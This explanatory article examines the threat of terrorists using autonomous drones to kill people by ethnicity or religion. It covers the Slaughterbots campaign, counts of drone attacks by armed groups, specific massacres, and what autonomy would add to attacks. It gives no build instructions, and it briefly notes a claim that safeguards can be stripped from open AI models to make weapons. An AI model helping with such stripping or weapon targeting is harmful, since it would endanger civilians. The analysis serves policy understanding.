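# Terrorist use of autonomous drones against demographic groups: how the threat is assessed and why it is classed as misuse

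## What is the scenario, and where did the concern come from?

Since the mid-2010s, AI researchers and arms control campaigners have warned that terrorists could use autonomous drones to kill people for belonging to a particular group. In this scenario, the attacker is a non-state armed group, extremist cell or individual, possibly supplied by a government. The weapon is a drone that needs little or no piloting. The attacker wants to kill or injure people because they belong to a demographic group, meaning one defined by a shared trait such as ethnicity, religion, sexuality, sex or age.

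The scenario combines three things that already exist separately: armies have begun to test drones that pick their own targets, non-state groups such as Islamic State use armed drones, and attacks on people for their religion or ethnicity have a long history. Warnings about the combination began as forecasts.

Researchers who classify AI risks count terrorist use of autonomous drones against demographic groups as misuse, which is harm that a person intends and uses an AI system to cause. Misuse differs from misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend, and from loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Breaking Defense's *Genocide Swarms & Assassin Drones* (2019) draws the contrast in its subheading, "Fear robots that obey the wrong human". The article draws on an interview with Stuart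 Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who did much to make the scenario known.

In the terrorist scenario a human is in charge of the drone, but officials have often responded to a different concern, that autonomous weapons will escape human control. Russell told Lucien Crowder (2017), who interviewed him for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, that a senior US defence official had checked with his experts and reported no risk of such weapons taking over the world like Skynet, the rogue software of the *Terminator* films. At a United Nations meeting in 2017, India's disarmament ambassador, Amandeep Gill, announced that "the robots are not taking over the world", a remark that opens Digital Trends' *'Slaughterbots' video is a real plea from scientists*.

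### Four degrees of autonomy

Drones differ in how much they leave to the person behind them. Four degrees are enough to follow the debate:

- A person flies a piloted drone over a video link and chooses the target.
- A programmed drone flies a route or goes to a place that someone fixed in advance. It does not choose a target; whoever picked the place has already done that.
- With automatic guidance at the end, a person flies the drone and picks the target, and software then keeps the drone on that target for the last stretch.
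- An autonomous drone, once launched, selects or follows a target by its own sensors and software. The person who launches it may have specified a kind of target but does not know which particular object or person it will strike.

Russell explains this last degree with chess programs. People write the program but do not decide its moves, and it soon reaches positions that nobody has seen before. Russell (2022), in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, adds that an autonomous weapon acts on what its camera registers after launch, which the operator could not have known beforehand. This does not require the machine to have intentions or awareness.

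An attack in the summer of 2026 shows how one aircraft can combine different degrees of autonomy. On July 6 Russian drones struck a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. According to Ukrainian experts, an operator programmed the drone to fly to the site, and its software picked the final target as it approached (Meduza, 2026, summarising a *New York Times* investigation). Until then, both armies had used machine vision on a large scale only to lock onto a target that an operator had already chosen. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. The finding rests on wreckage and code that Ukrainian officials and specialists examined, so it comes from one side of a war. By their account, the software had learned to recognise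 kinds of object, which is a different task from telling one group of people from another.

Most public discussion does not distinguish the four degrees, partly because of the word "drone". Russell admitted to Crowder that he and his colleagues kept using it for autonomous weapons "for want of a better word", although they knew it properly meant a remotely piloted aircraft. They also knew the usage upset American officials, who did not want their piloted drones included in treaty talks.

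Writers also use evidence about one degree of autonomy to support claims about another. The Breaking Defense article describes small drones that recognise a person's face and kill them, then reports that such weapons have "already been tried". Its two examples are Islamic State's flying bombs and the attempt to assassinate Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, with exploding drones, but it gives no indication that software chose the target in either case. This matters for the scenario because the attacker alone decides who the victims are when a drone is piloted or programmed. An autonomous drone could single out members of a demographic group only if its software could infer membership from its sensor data, which is a much stronger claim about the technology.

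### From accidental to deliberate killing

The campaign against autonomous weapons began with a different fear, that of accidents. In February 2013 Human Rights Watch wrote to Russell asking him to support a ban, and raised the possibility that robots might accidentally shoot children playing with toy guns. A UN report that year warned that the weapons might hit civilians by mistake. In 2014 governments began discussing the weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately.

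Russell came to think that focusing on accidents was a strategic mistake. When he was invited to address the treaty meeting in Geneva in 2015, he tried to appeal to governments' self-interest by arguing that autonomous weapons would become "cheap, selective, scalable weapons of mass destruction". In *Robots in war*, Russell (2016) explained that a weapon is scalable if having more of it is enough to do more harm. Kalashnikovs are not scalable in this sense, because a million of them need a million soldiers and something like a nation-state to support them. Only a few people would be needed to acquire and program a million autonomous weapons, so he argued that these weapons would tip the balance of power towards terrorists, criminal organisations and other non-state actors.

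The concern about demographic groups follows from the word "selective", and it reverses the assumption behind the older fear. The toy-gun case depends on software being bad at telling people apart, whereas a massacre of one group by autonomous drones depends on software being good at it, or at least good enough for a killer who does not mind errors. Campaigners have continued to make both points. In a single paragraph, *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons*, from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, warns that the weapons could pick out groups by "perceived age, gender, race, ethnicity or religious dress" and that facial recognition makes more mistakes with women and people of colour. These can both be true, but the mistakes would limit how well such targeting worked.

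### The open letter of 2015

Russell and the AI researcher Toby Walsh announced an open letter on autonomous weapons on July 28, 2015, at an AI conference in Buenos Aires. More than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and 11,000 other people signed it within a day, according to *Open letter on AI weapons* (Tegmark, 2015). Max Tegmark is a physicist and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which helped to organise the letter. Russell later put the totals at 4,667 researchers and nearly 27,000 others. The copy that Stop Killer Robots (2015) circulated lists Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, among the signatories.

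The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) covers weapons that "select and engage targets without human intervention", such as armed quadcopters that search for people who meet pre-defined criteria. It excludes cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones. The signatories judged autonomous weapons feasible "within years, not decades".

They argue that if one major military power pushes ahead with the weapons, the others will follow. They say armies will mass-produce the weapons because they need no rare or costly materials, and that it is then only a matter of time before the weapons reach the black market and, through it, terrorists, dictators and warlords bent on ethnic cleansing. They then list what the weapons would be ideal for, ending with "selectively killing a particular ethnic group".

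The signatories mentioned all three parts of the scenario but did not fully combine them. They linked ethnic cleansing to warlords and named terrorists separately. They expected a terrorist cell to get an autonomous weapon that an army had paid to develop, rather than develop one itself. They cited no cases in support, only the comparison with the Kalashnikov. They asked for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control", reasoning that states could not leak weapons they had never mass-produced.

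### "Slaughterbots" and its sequel

Two years later, Russell thought the message was still not reaching the public or the officials who made the decisions. He wrote a one-page outline for a short film, and the production company Space Digital turned it into a script that, he said, kept little of his original. The Future of Life Institute paid for the film. "Slaughterbots" runs just under eight minutes and premiered at the Geneva treaty meeting in November 2017.

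The film has two storylines. In one, the head of an arms manufacturer presents a tiny autonomous quadcopter to an audience and promotes it for selective mass attacks. In the other, a series of atrocities kills members of the US Congress and university students in several countries, among others. Common Dreams (2017) described the students as human rights advocates, and according to Breaking Defense the murdered politicians all come from one party. These victims are selected for their political opinions, so the film's scenario is similar to demographic targeting but not a direct example of it. The film also doesn't identify the attackers, so later accounts that call them terrorists have added that detail.

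The company, its chief executive and the attacks in the film are fictional, and the drone in the executive's hand is computer-generated. Many of Russell's AI colleagues still thought the sales presentation was real. When Crowder asked about the executive's boast that nothing could stop the product, Russell replied that a salesman would of course say so, but added that he knew of no effective countermeasures.

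Other parts were claims about the real world, which Russell made in his own name. He appears at the end of the film to tell viewers that it is "more than just speculation" and that it shows the results of combining and miniaturising existing technologies. He told Crowder that a weapon like the one in the film would take a good engineering effort but no research breakthrough, and guessed that a crash programme modelled on the Manhattan Project could produce it in less than two years. The Russian ambassador in Geneva said such weapons were 25 or 30 years away, and the defence analyst Paul Scharre soon disputed that such swarms could cause mass destruction.

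Russell's estimate was for a project with the resources of a state at war. His assessment of small attackers was much less alarming. He told Crowder that non-state groups would find it easier over time to make autonomous weapons in small quantities, but that if you were making only a few dozen, you "may as well pilot them yourself", since human pilots were for the time being more effective. Autonomy would be worthwhile only for attacks using tens of thousands of weapons. On that view, a terrorist without access to an army's stockpile would have little reason to want autonomy. The judgment dates from 2017 and depends on how good the software is and how hard it is to obtain, both of which have changed.

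The sequel, "Slaughterbots – if human: kill()", was released on November 30, 2021, shortly before another review of the treaty. This time the makers put non-state attackers in the foreground. The press release, Future of Life Institute's *Slaughterbots Sequel Warns of Widespread Proliferation of Lethal AI* (2021), describes a world in which the weapons serve "any group seeking to achieve scalable violence against a specific group, individual, or population". Hambling's *'If Human, Kill'* (2021) matches the film's scenes to real events and products. The massacre of voters at a polling station recalls the weapon that reportedly killed an Iranian nuclear scientist, the robot bank robbers resemble an armed robot dog that was not autonomous, and the attack on a nightclub uses quadcopters like some shown at a recent arms fair. Every machine in the film picks its own victims, although the real systems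 it draws on vary in autonomy.

The institute also stated as fact that slaughterbots had appeared on the battlefield. Its example was Libya, where, according to a 2021 UN report, Turkish-made Kargu drones had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating fighters in 2020. Russell accepted this as autonomous use, while Hambling wrote only that autonomous drones "may" have been used there. Hambling also quotes Arthur Holland Michel, a researcher at the UN's disarmament institute, who objected that both films show the weapons as precise when real ones were still crude and unreliable. His objection is directly relevant to demographic targeting, the use that requires the most capable software.

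### Later statements

Over the following years the scenario became more explicit, without a matching increase in evidence for its demographic part. The 2019 Breaking Defense article combined all three parts: a terrorist group, a drone swarm, and victims sorted by whether they look white, Black or Asian. The journalist, not Russell, states the idea there, and supports it with the example of a Google program that had mislabelled Black people, which is a case of software failing at recognition. Russell said in the interview that the obstacle lay in mass production. He conceded that no agency could catch everyone who made a few drones, but said a treaty with inspections could prevent large-scale manufacture.

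By 2022 Russell was making the demographic claim himself, writing that a swarm with the right programming could kill every man and boy in a city aged 12 to 60, or everyone of a given ethnicity or religion. He did not explain how software would identify a person's religion. The institute's word "perceived" is more careful, since a camera records how people look, not which group they belong to. Replying to a BBC lecture Russell gave in 2021, the political theorist Alex Leveringhaus granted that a case could be made for banning small anti-personnel weapons but thought it unclear that they were on a par with weapons of mass destruction, according to the University of Surrey's *Reith lectures miss the point in debate about AI in the military*.

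In 2026 the campaigners began to describe the threat as present rather than future. On August 25, the day after the news of the Zaporizhzhia deaths, the UN and the Red Cross still described the world as "dangerously close" to machines targeting humans autonomously, in AsiaOne's *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026). By November Russell's warnings about misuse had widened beyond drones. He told an Estonian broadcaster that people could strip the safeguards from freely available AI models and use them to make biological weapons, according to Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026). On November 21 Tegmark, still using the film's term, declared that "Slaughterbots are killing innocent civilians and proliferating to bad actors," in Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration*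 (2026). If the Ukrainian findings are right, the Zaporizhzhia deaths support his claim about civilians, but he named no group or attack to support his claim about bad actors.

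## What have armed groups and extremists done with drones?

Armed groups now routinely use drones in war, and extremists elsewhere keep trying to. Armed Conflict Location & Event Data (ACLED), an organisation that logs political violence around the world, found in *What's driving conflict today?* (2025) that 469 non-state groups had used a drone in an attack in the five years to December 2025, 58 of them for the first time in 2025. The total includes gangs, militias and drug cartels as well as insurgents.

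There is much less evidence from outside war zones. Fighters in a war film their strikes, so researchers can count them, but most cases from countries at peace are plots that police stopped. These plots show what someone wanted to do, but not whether it would have worked.

### In war zones

Hezbollah, the Iranian-backed armed group in Lebanon, was the first insurgent group known to have a drone programme. It flew Iranian-made surveillance drones over Israel as early as 2004 and later sent drones carrying explosives, as Paterson and Khalil recount in *The ungoverned sky* (2026), a policy brief for Australia's Lowy Institute. Hamas, the Palestinian Islamist group, built up its drones more slowly and eventually received Iranian help too.

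Islamic State relied on off-the-shelf quadcopters in Syria and Iraq, using them to direct artillery and car bombs, film propaganda and drop grenades. It also scouted Syria's Tabqa air base with drones before capturing it in 2014. Paterson and Khalil credit the group with the methods that extremists in other countries have since tried to copy.

The Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, have used long-range drones to strike targets in Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Israel, with Iranian support. A drone that flies that far to a fixed site is most likely programmed, whereas a quadcopter over a battlefield usually has a pilot watching through its camera.

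On October 7, 2023, Hamas used more than 100 modified commercial drones in its attack on Israel. Some hit surveillance equipment at the border, which made it harder for the Israeli army to follow the raid and slowed its response. Others dropped munitions on tanks, soldiers, first responders and civilians. Gunmen on the ground did most of the killing, and the drones helped them get past the border defenses.

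In West Africa, armed groups took about three years to go from a failed first attempt to regular drone warfare. In September 2023 JNIM, al-Qaeda's affiliate in the Sahel, flew a quadcopter over a rival militia in central Mali and dropped two bombs, neither of which exploded. By mid-November 2026 it had carried out 187 drone attacks, according to ACLED data first published in *African insurgents take war to the skies with off-the-shelf drones* (Corey-Boulet, Lewis and colleagues, 2026). The militia was drawn from the Dogon ethnic group, but it was also an armed opponent in its own camp, so the 2023 attack is not a clear case of demographic targeting.

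Much of the groups' skill with drones came from other wars. The Azawad Liberation Front (FLA), a Tuareg-led separatist group that sometimes fights alongside JNIM, told Corey-Boulet and colleagues that Ukrainians had given its members a 30-day drone course in 2023. Ukraine's foreign ministry denies supporting illegal armed groups in the region. In April 2026 the FLA and JNIM filmed their drones striking Malian troops and the Russian paramilitaries who support them. UN experts say Islamic State sent 13 trainers from the Middle East to its affiliates in the region. One affiliate, Islamic State West Africa Province, used armed drones in October 2025 when it attacked four Nigerian army positions at once and killed five soldiers (Solano, *Drone Terror Rising*, 2026).

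Most of the West African attacks were on soldiers, militias and their bases. *AI-Enabled Purple Teaming for Counter-Drone Security in Sahel* (Lyammouri and Milnes, 2026) examined 245 incidents in seven countries and found that 69% were strikes on fixed sites such as army bases, militia camps and police posts. The groups have used drones mainly to take away the control of the air that governments used to have. Attacking these targets is very different from hunting civilians by ethnicity, but people who learn to fly drones against an army can also fly them against a village.

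### How many attacks?

For Mexico, Colombia and West Africa, different sources give widely different counts of drone attacks. CSIS's *Illicit Innovation* reports yearly figures from Mexico's defence ministry. *Mapping Weaponized Drone Attacks Attributed to Mexican Drug Cartels, 2021-2025* (Doctor, Cubukcu and colleagues, 2026) gives a separate count, based on public information and made for NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha. The Guardian gives two sets of figures for Colombia, where insurgents are the main drone users. The West African counts come from ACLED and from Lyammouri and Milnes.

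| Where | Who counted | Recorded drone attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Mexico | Defence ministry | 5 (2020), 107 (2021), 233 (2022), 260 (first half of 2023) |
| Mexico | Doctor and colleagues | 221 (2021 to 2025) |
| Colombia | Defence ministry | 0 (2023), 61 (2024), 333 (2025) |
| Colombia | ACLED | 38 (2024), 149 (2025) |
| Four West African countries, JNIM and Tuareg separatists only | ACLED | 235 (2023 to mid-November 2026) |
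| Seven countries in the Sahel and around Lake Chad | Lyammouri and Milnes | 245 (September 2023 to early July 2026) |

The figures for Mexico are the furthest apart. The ministry recorded 600 attacks in the two and a half years from the start of 2021, while the researchers found 221 in five years. Part of the gap is probably because the researchers used ACLED data, which counts all strikes by one group on the same day and in the same place as a single event. Attacks on remote villages may also never reach the news. People who cite the ministry's better-known figures as proof of a steep rise should add that an independent count is far lower.

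A few days of fighting can account for most of a group's drone incidents in a year. Small Wars Journal (2026), summarising the NCITE findings, reports that the cartel La Nueva Familia Michoacana accounted for 20 incidents in 2024, 15 of them within 72 hours in March. The researchers could not tell which group was responsible for 136 of the 221 incidents.

The think tank that published Lyammouri and Milnes's study had earlier counted a little over 30 attacks in the Sahel up to June 2025. The jump to 245 a year later probably reflects fuller records and a wider area as well as more attacks. ADF Magazine, a US Africa Command publication, reports nearly 60 insurgent drone attacks across Africa in 2025, almost triple the number for 2024. All these counts show a rise, but none is reliable enough to show how steep it is.

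Only 27 of the 221 Mexican incidents were fatal, and they killed 77 people. CSIS notes that conventional firearms still kill far more people in both Mexico and Colombia, and that armed groups use drones largely to frighten people. Constant drone attacks also reportedly drove some 600 residents out of one town in the Mexican state of Guerrero in 2023.

Totals for "terrorist" drone attacks also depend on who counts as a terrorist. The United States designated six Mexican cartels as foreign terrorist organisations in 2025. NCITE (2026) now attributes about 13% of drone attacks by designated terrorist groups worldwide to cartels, whose motives are mostly commercial.

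These totals do not separate attacks by motive or by the drone's degree of autonomy, so they don't measure how often attackers chose victims for their ethnicity or religion. The online map *Targeted Small Drone Attacks on Civilians* is more relevant because it focuses on attacks on civilians, but according to its disclaimer, it is incomplete and the incidents have not been fully validated.

### Plots outside war zones

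Extremists considered using remote-controlled aircraft long before consumer drones existed. Members of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve agent on the Tokyo subway in 1995, explored using a remote-controlled helicopter. In 2011 US police arrested Rezwan Ferdaus, an American supporter of al-Qaeda who planned to fly three remote-controlled aircraft carrying explosives into the Pentagon and the Capitol. Paterson and Khalil begin their list of domestic cases with these two, and most of the later entries date from 2023 onwards.

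Several recent plots involved using a drone as a weapon. An American influenced by accelerationism, the far-right idea that violence can hasten the collapse of society, planned to fly a drone carrying explosives into a power station in Nashville. He pleaded guilty in September 2025, as Dass reports in *Persistent Threat of Drone-Enabled Lone Actor Terrorism* (2026). In October 2025 Belgian authorities uncovered a jihadist plot to attack the prime minister, Bart De Wever, and other politicians with a drone. In November 2025 Australian police arrested seven people in Queensland and found explosive material, home-made guns and a drone with a bomb mounted on it.

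Other plotters used drones to scout targets or carry weapons. A member of the Michigan National Guard who planned a mass shooting at a US military base for Islamic State had used a drone to watch the entrances, according to court documents that Dass cites. A would-be assassin of Donald Trump used one for reconnaissance in 2024. In India, an Islamic State cell received weapons that drones had dropped near the border. In the latest case Dass describes, from March 2026, Kuwaiti intelligence arrested an alleged Hezbollah cell that had at least half a dozen small drones and accused it of planning attacks on infrastructure.

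Only a few attackers got as far as launching an armed drone. The best-known cases are the attempts to assassinate Nicolás Maduro in 2018 and Mustafa al-Kadhimi, then Iraq's prime minister, in 2021. Both men survived. Paterson and Khalil record no deaths from drones in their domestic cases. Dass finds that most plots by lone attackers failed. He thinks a successful attack would probably cause more panic than physical damage, because small commercial drones cannot carry much.

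Paterson and Khalil write that drone plots have increased sharply over the past five years. Their examples fit that claim, but they do not give yearly totals. Police have also been looking harder for drones, so some of the increase may be plots they would previously have missed.

### Attacks on demographic groups

In four cases the victims or intended victims shared a religion, a sexuality or an ethnicity. No drone hurt anyone in the cases where the attacker's motive is clear. Drones were used in killing dozens of people, but the motive for those killings is disputed.

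#### Christchurch, 2019

The gunman who attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, used a drone to look over his targets beforehand. He chose his victims because they were Muslims, and he killed them with guns. Nothing in Paterson and Khalil's account suggests that the drone was autonomous.

#### Phoenix, 2024

US authorities arrested an Arizona teenager who was planning an Islamic State-inspired attack on the Phoenix Pride parade, using a drone carrying explosives. Paterson and Khalil do not quote him on his reasons, but he presumably chose a Pride parade in order to attack gay, bisexual and transgender people. Of the four cases, this is the closest to the terrorist scenario, since a lone extremist wanted to kill members of a demographic group with the drone itself. But he never carried out the attack, and he would not have needed software to recognise his targets, because they would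 have gathered at a published time and place.

#### Rakhine State, Myanmar, August 2024

On August 5, 2024, drones and mortars struck a crowd of thousands of Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in western Myanmar. They had gathered on the bank of the Naf River near the town of Maungdaw, hoping to cross into Bangladesh. They were fleeing a battle for the town between Myanmar's army and the Arakan Army, an armed group of the ethnic Rakhine majority.

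Estimates of the death toll vary widely. The UN human rights chief referred to "dozens", while the Associated Press reported that artillery and drones may have killed at least 150, according to ABC News' *UN rights chief raises alarm about Myanmar's Rohingya civilians trapped by fighting*. Fortify Rights (2024), a human rights group that interviewed survivors, put the toll at more than 100 over two days, including dozens of people it says Arakan Army soldiers shot on August 6. The Special Advisory Council for Myanmar (2024), a group of independent experts, cited credible reports of up to 200 deaths on August 5 alone. None of these figures separates drone deaths from deaths caused by shells or bullets.

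*Dozens of Rohingya killed in drone attack while fleeing Myanmar, witnesses say* (Naing, McPherson and Ghoshal, 2024) reports that three witnesses blamed the Arakan Army for the attack. Fortify Rights also holds the group responsible. The Arakan Army denied it and blamed Myanmar's army. The UN said it was unclear who had carried out the attack, although it named the Arakan Army among those who had bombarded towns and villages indiscriminately with drones and artillery. Journalists at DW compared the accounts and found that some contradicted each other and many were vague about time and place. The Arakan Army is the more likely attacker because survivors gave similar accounts to several organisations, but the UN had reason to be cautious.

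The motive is even harder to establish. International IDEA's *Myanmar* (2024) reports that Fortify Rights concluded the Arakan Army attacked because Rohingya fighters working with Myanmar's army were present. By that account, the attackers were targeting an armed enemy and did not care how many civilians they killed. That is different from setting out to kill Rohingya as such, though the difference is smaller when the target is a crowd of thousands, nearly all of them from one persecuted minority.

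Witnesses described bombs falling from drones. None of them described anything suggesting that the drones selected targets autonomously. This was unnecessary because anyone watching a video feed could have seen the crowd on the riverbank.

#### El Fasher, Sudan, September 2025

On September 19, 2025, a drone strike hit the al-Safiya mosque in El Fasher, a besieged city in Darfur, during dawn prayers. A Sudanese doctors' network quoted in AP's *Sudanese paramilitary group reportedly kills 43 in mosque drone strike* (2025) first put the death toll at 43. Darfur24 reported that the UN Fact-Finding Mission for Sudan later put it at 75 or more, including children.

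Doctors, rescuers and eyewitnesses blamed the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), the paramilitary group that had been besieging the city. The RSF made no immediate comment, The New Arab reported. The group has been at war with Sudan's army since 2023. ACLED classes it as a non-state group, but it does not have to rely on hobby drones. Networks linked to the United Arab Emirates supply its drone technology, according to ACLED findings in The Independent's *Drones are making Sudan's war even deadlier for civilians* (2026).

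Reports differ on the type of drone. On the day of the strike, one article in the Sudan Tribune (2025) described missiles fired from a drone, while another described a "suicide drone" that hit the mosque. A piloted or a programmed drone could have carried out either kind of attack, because a mosque does not move and the time of dawn prayer is known. Whether the drone was piloted or programmed, a person would have chosen the building.

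Sudan War Monitor, a news site that follows the conflict, thought the strike was probably revenge, because several senior RSF commanders had reportedly just died in the fighting. But it also said that El Fasher had become the last refuge for displaced families from the Zaghawa and other African tribes, and that the killings had deepened fears of "demographic cleansing". The UN human rights office was concerned at the time about ethnically motivated killings in the area, and the UN envoy to Sudan had warned months earlier of a growing "ethnicisation of the conflict", as The National reported. Although the target was a mosque, religion is an unlikely motive because most RSF fighters are also Muslim. An ethnic motive would fit the RSF's wider conduct in Darfur, but there is no proof that this strike had one.

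This single attack killed about as many people as all the Mexican drone attacks in the NCITE count combined. The RSF's foreign suppliers probably explain much of the difference, since the cartels mostly drop small explosives from commercial drones. So far, access to heavier weapons has affected death tolls in attacks by non-state groups more than any advance in software.

### Has a drone chosen its own human target?

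No non-state group appears to have carried out a confirmed attack in which the drone itself selected the person it struck. The two best-known reports of autonomous attacks on people, from Libya in 2020 and Zaporizhzhia in 2026, concern forces fighting for a government.

In the West African attacks that Solano describes in her article, the groups used cheap commercial quadcopters fitted with explosives, and she does not say that any of these chose its own target. However, the web version of the article opens with a list of key points, labelled as AI-generated, that includes the claim that terrorist groups are increasingly using autonomous drones that work without human operators.

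The word "swarm" causes similar confusion. On March 11, 2026, the FLA sent about 25 drones in two waves against a military camp at Gao airport in Mali, and many reports called this a drone swarm. Lyammouri and Milnes also use the word, but they explain in a footnote that the attack does not meet the definitions of NATO or the US Department of Homeland Security, which require the drones to be autonomous and to communicate in flight. By that standard, the FLA launched many drones at once, which takes many trained people or careful planning but does not require the drones to make decisions themselves.

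The most advanced technique recorded in West Africa may involve some automatic guidance. Lyammouri and Milnes describe FLA footage in which operators adjust the "lock" on a target after a first hit. Even if software then held the drone on course, a person had picked the target, and Lyammouri and Milnes treat the footage as evidence of the operators' skill. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) similarly judge in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* that the expertise spreading from conflict zones in general has so far been "human skill, not AI knowledge".

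A first autonomous attack could still go unnoticed. Video of a strike does not show whether a pilot or a program made the final decision, and survivors cannot tell either. The Zaporizhzhia finding depended on wreckage and code, but investigators have had little access to northern Rakhine or El Fasher. An autonomous attack there might therefore be recorded as an ordinary drone strike.

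## What would autonomy add to a drone attack?

Autonomy would mainly let a group use more drones at once. Someone flying a drone over a video link can manage only one at a time, so a group with ten pilots can fly about ten. If the drones could find and choose targets themselves, the same ten people could in principle launch hundreds. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms* (2021), Russell compared this with Google, which handles billions of searches by adding computers rather than billions of staff.

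Human attention limits how many drones one operator can control. Zachary Kallenborn, who studies drones and unconventional weapons, examined this limit in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (2020), written for a US Air Force research centre. He explains that an operator has to follow what the drone's sensors pick up, watch for threats and decide when to strike, and that every extra drone adds to the load. A group can recruit more operators, but that cancels any saving. With tens or hundreds of thousands of drones, having one operator for each armed drone would be infeasible. In the podcast he said a security guard can watch 50 screens because nothing happens in most of the corridors, whereas in a battle everything moves and the people on the screen are trying to hide.

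Autonomy eases this limit gradually. Each task that software takes over, such as avoiding obstacles or keeping formation, frees some of the operator's attention. Someone who only approves strikes can supervise more drones than someone who flies them, though Kallenborn thinks even approving strikes would become unmanageable in a large swarm. The number of operators stops limiting the attack only when software also selects the targets. Even then, people have to obtain, prepare and launch the drones.

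Programmed flight also lets a group attack a fixed site with more drones than it has pilots, even if the drones can't choose targets. In January 2018 rebels in Syria sent 13 home-made drones against two Russian bases. War on the Rocks, a defence policy site, reports that the drones followed satellite navigation to a place set in advance. Russia said it had stopped them all and that nobody was hurt. Kallenborn calls this "drones en masse" rather than a swarm. Target selection would also let a group attack many people whose positions nobody knew at launch, and predictions of citywide massacres depend on that ability.

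### Skill, radio links and distance

Flying an armed drone well takes practice, which is why training courses and visiting instructors mattered so much in West Africa. Software can replace some of that skill. Martyshchenko, reporting on Ukraine's forces for Radio Svoboda, quotes an admirer of the technology as saying it could spot a target a kilometre away before the pilot did.

Autonomy would reduce a group's need for skilled people only if someone else had already made the software work. Kallenborn judged that getting drones to communicate and adapt to each other was a significant technical challenge, especially for non-state groups. He and John Sullivan, a retired police lieutenant, also write in HSToday's *From Autonomy to Swarms* that swarming would make an attack more expensive and harder to carry out. A group that wrote its own software would need fewer pilots but would have to find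 good engineers, who may be scarcer, while a group that bought a finished product would need neither.

Autonomy also makes a drone less dependent on its radio link. A drone that no longer needs instructions can carry on when jamming cuts it off from its pilot. Kallenborn and Sullivan consider this a problem for police forces, which have often relied on jamming. This claimed benefit has the best evidence behind it, because it is a large part of why armies want the technology. In September 2026 the Ukrainian news agency UNN reported that AI was helping drones and missiles to navigate, recognise targets and correct their course despite electronic interference.

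Distance is a weaker argument for autonomy, because a programmed drone already gives the operator much of the protection that an autonomous one would. The Houthis were striking targets in other countries long before anyone reported a drone choosing a human victim. Kallenborn and Sullivan do list lower risk to the operator among the advantages of autonomy, and an attacker who does not have to stay and fly the drone is harder to catch than one who does.

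Another claim is that autonomy would reduce the number of people an attack needs. When Human Rights Watch first wrote to Russell, it argued that robots would lack the compassion that can stop a soldier from killing civilians. Compassion is a weak safeguard against a terrorist who has already decided to kill, but large attacks need accomplices, who can have doubts and grievances. Kallenborn recalled in the podcast that an al-Qaeda member had testified against the group over a bombing in Kenya because it had not paid for his wife's caesarean. His point was that police can still break up groups, whatever technology the groups use. That would be harder if a large attack needed only a few people, because fewer could change sides.

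### How far had autonomy spread by late 2026?

The war in Ukraine has spread these abilities more than anything else. *KI am Schlachtfeld* (Fuchs, 2026), an article in the Austrian newspaper *Kronen Zeitung*, reports that both sides use huge numbers of drones and that AI increasingly helps to fly them. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, has warned that AI could be leading battlefield decisions as early as 2027 (Kakissis, 2026, *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*). In *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe (2026) expects the competition to lead to drones that select and attack targets without human intervention.

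Press reports from the same few months seem to conflict on whether software has already replaced the drone operator. UNN reported that the technology could not yet fully do so, while Martyshchenko's report carried the headline that drones were finding and hitting targets "without an operator". Both can be right, because they may be describing different tasks. Software that helps with navigation or holds a drone on a chosen target has become common, but in the summer of 2026 it was still unusual for software to pick the final target, as reportedly happened in Zaporizhzhia.

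Some consumer drones also have some of these abilities. They can fly a planned route, and Russell pointed out in 2021 that hobbyists could already buy one that recognises its owner's face and body and films them surfing. Such a drone follows a person whom the user has shown it, which is very different from searching a street for strangers who share a trait.

Drone light shows prove that one team can keep thousands of drones in the air, but not that the drones can make decisions together. By 2022, according to Russell, corporate events routinely featured more than 3,000 quadcopters in perfect formation. Kallenborn used the thousand-drone display at the 2018 Winter Olympics as an example of how complex a swarm's behaviour can be. But show drones normally fly paths that a choreographer has plotted beforehand, which by Kallenborn's own definition makes them drones en masse rather than a swarm.

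Arms manufacturers advertise much more. The Turkish company STM has advertised its Kargu drone as having face recognition and an "autonomous hit" capability, according to the World Economic Forum (2022). Advertisements are poor evidence of how well a weapon works. Russell himself was puzzled in 2021 that the publicly known technology was not further along, and he knew of no product that could fight in large numbers as a coordinated unit.

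A small group can buy drones in a shop that fly programmed routes or follow a person. Automatic guidance at the end of a flight is probably the next ability such groups will gain, and footage of drones "locking" on to targets in Mali suggests that some may already have it. Software that selects human targets is much harder to obtain, because a group would need a government sponsor, a weapon diverted from an army or its own engineers.

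Russell said in the podcast that he and three good graduate students, perhaps with help from colleagues in robotics, could take six to eight weeks to build a single weapon that would find a particular person. Kallenborn was more sceptical about what violent groups can manage. He cited Aum Shinrikyo, which had about a billion dollars and still failed to make botulinum toxin. One member fell into a vat of what the cult believed was the toxin and was unharmed. Russell replied that companies already sell autonomous weapons, whereas nobody sells biological ones.

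Russell identified the important difference in his reply, but his estimate was for expert researchers building a single prototype, which is not the same as a dependable weapon. Both men spoke before AI systems could write long programs on request, an ability that may since have helped less skilled groups.

### The dispute over "Slaughterbots"

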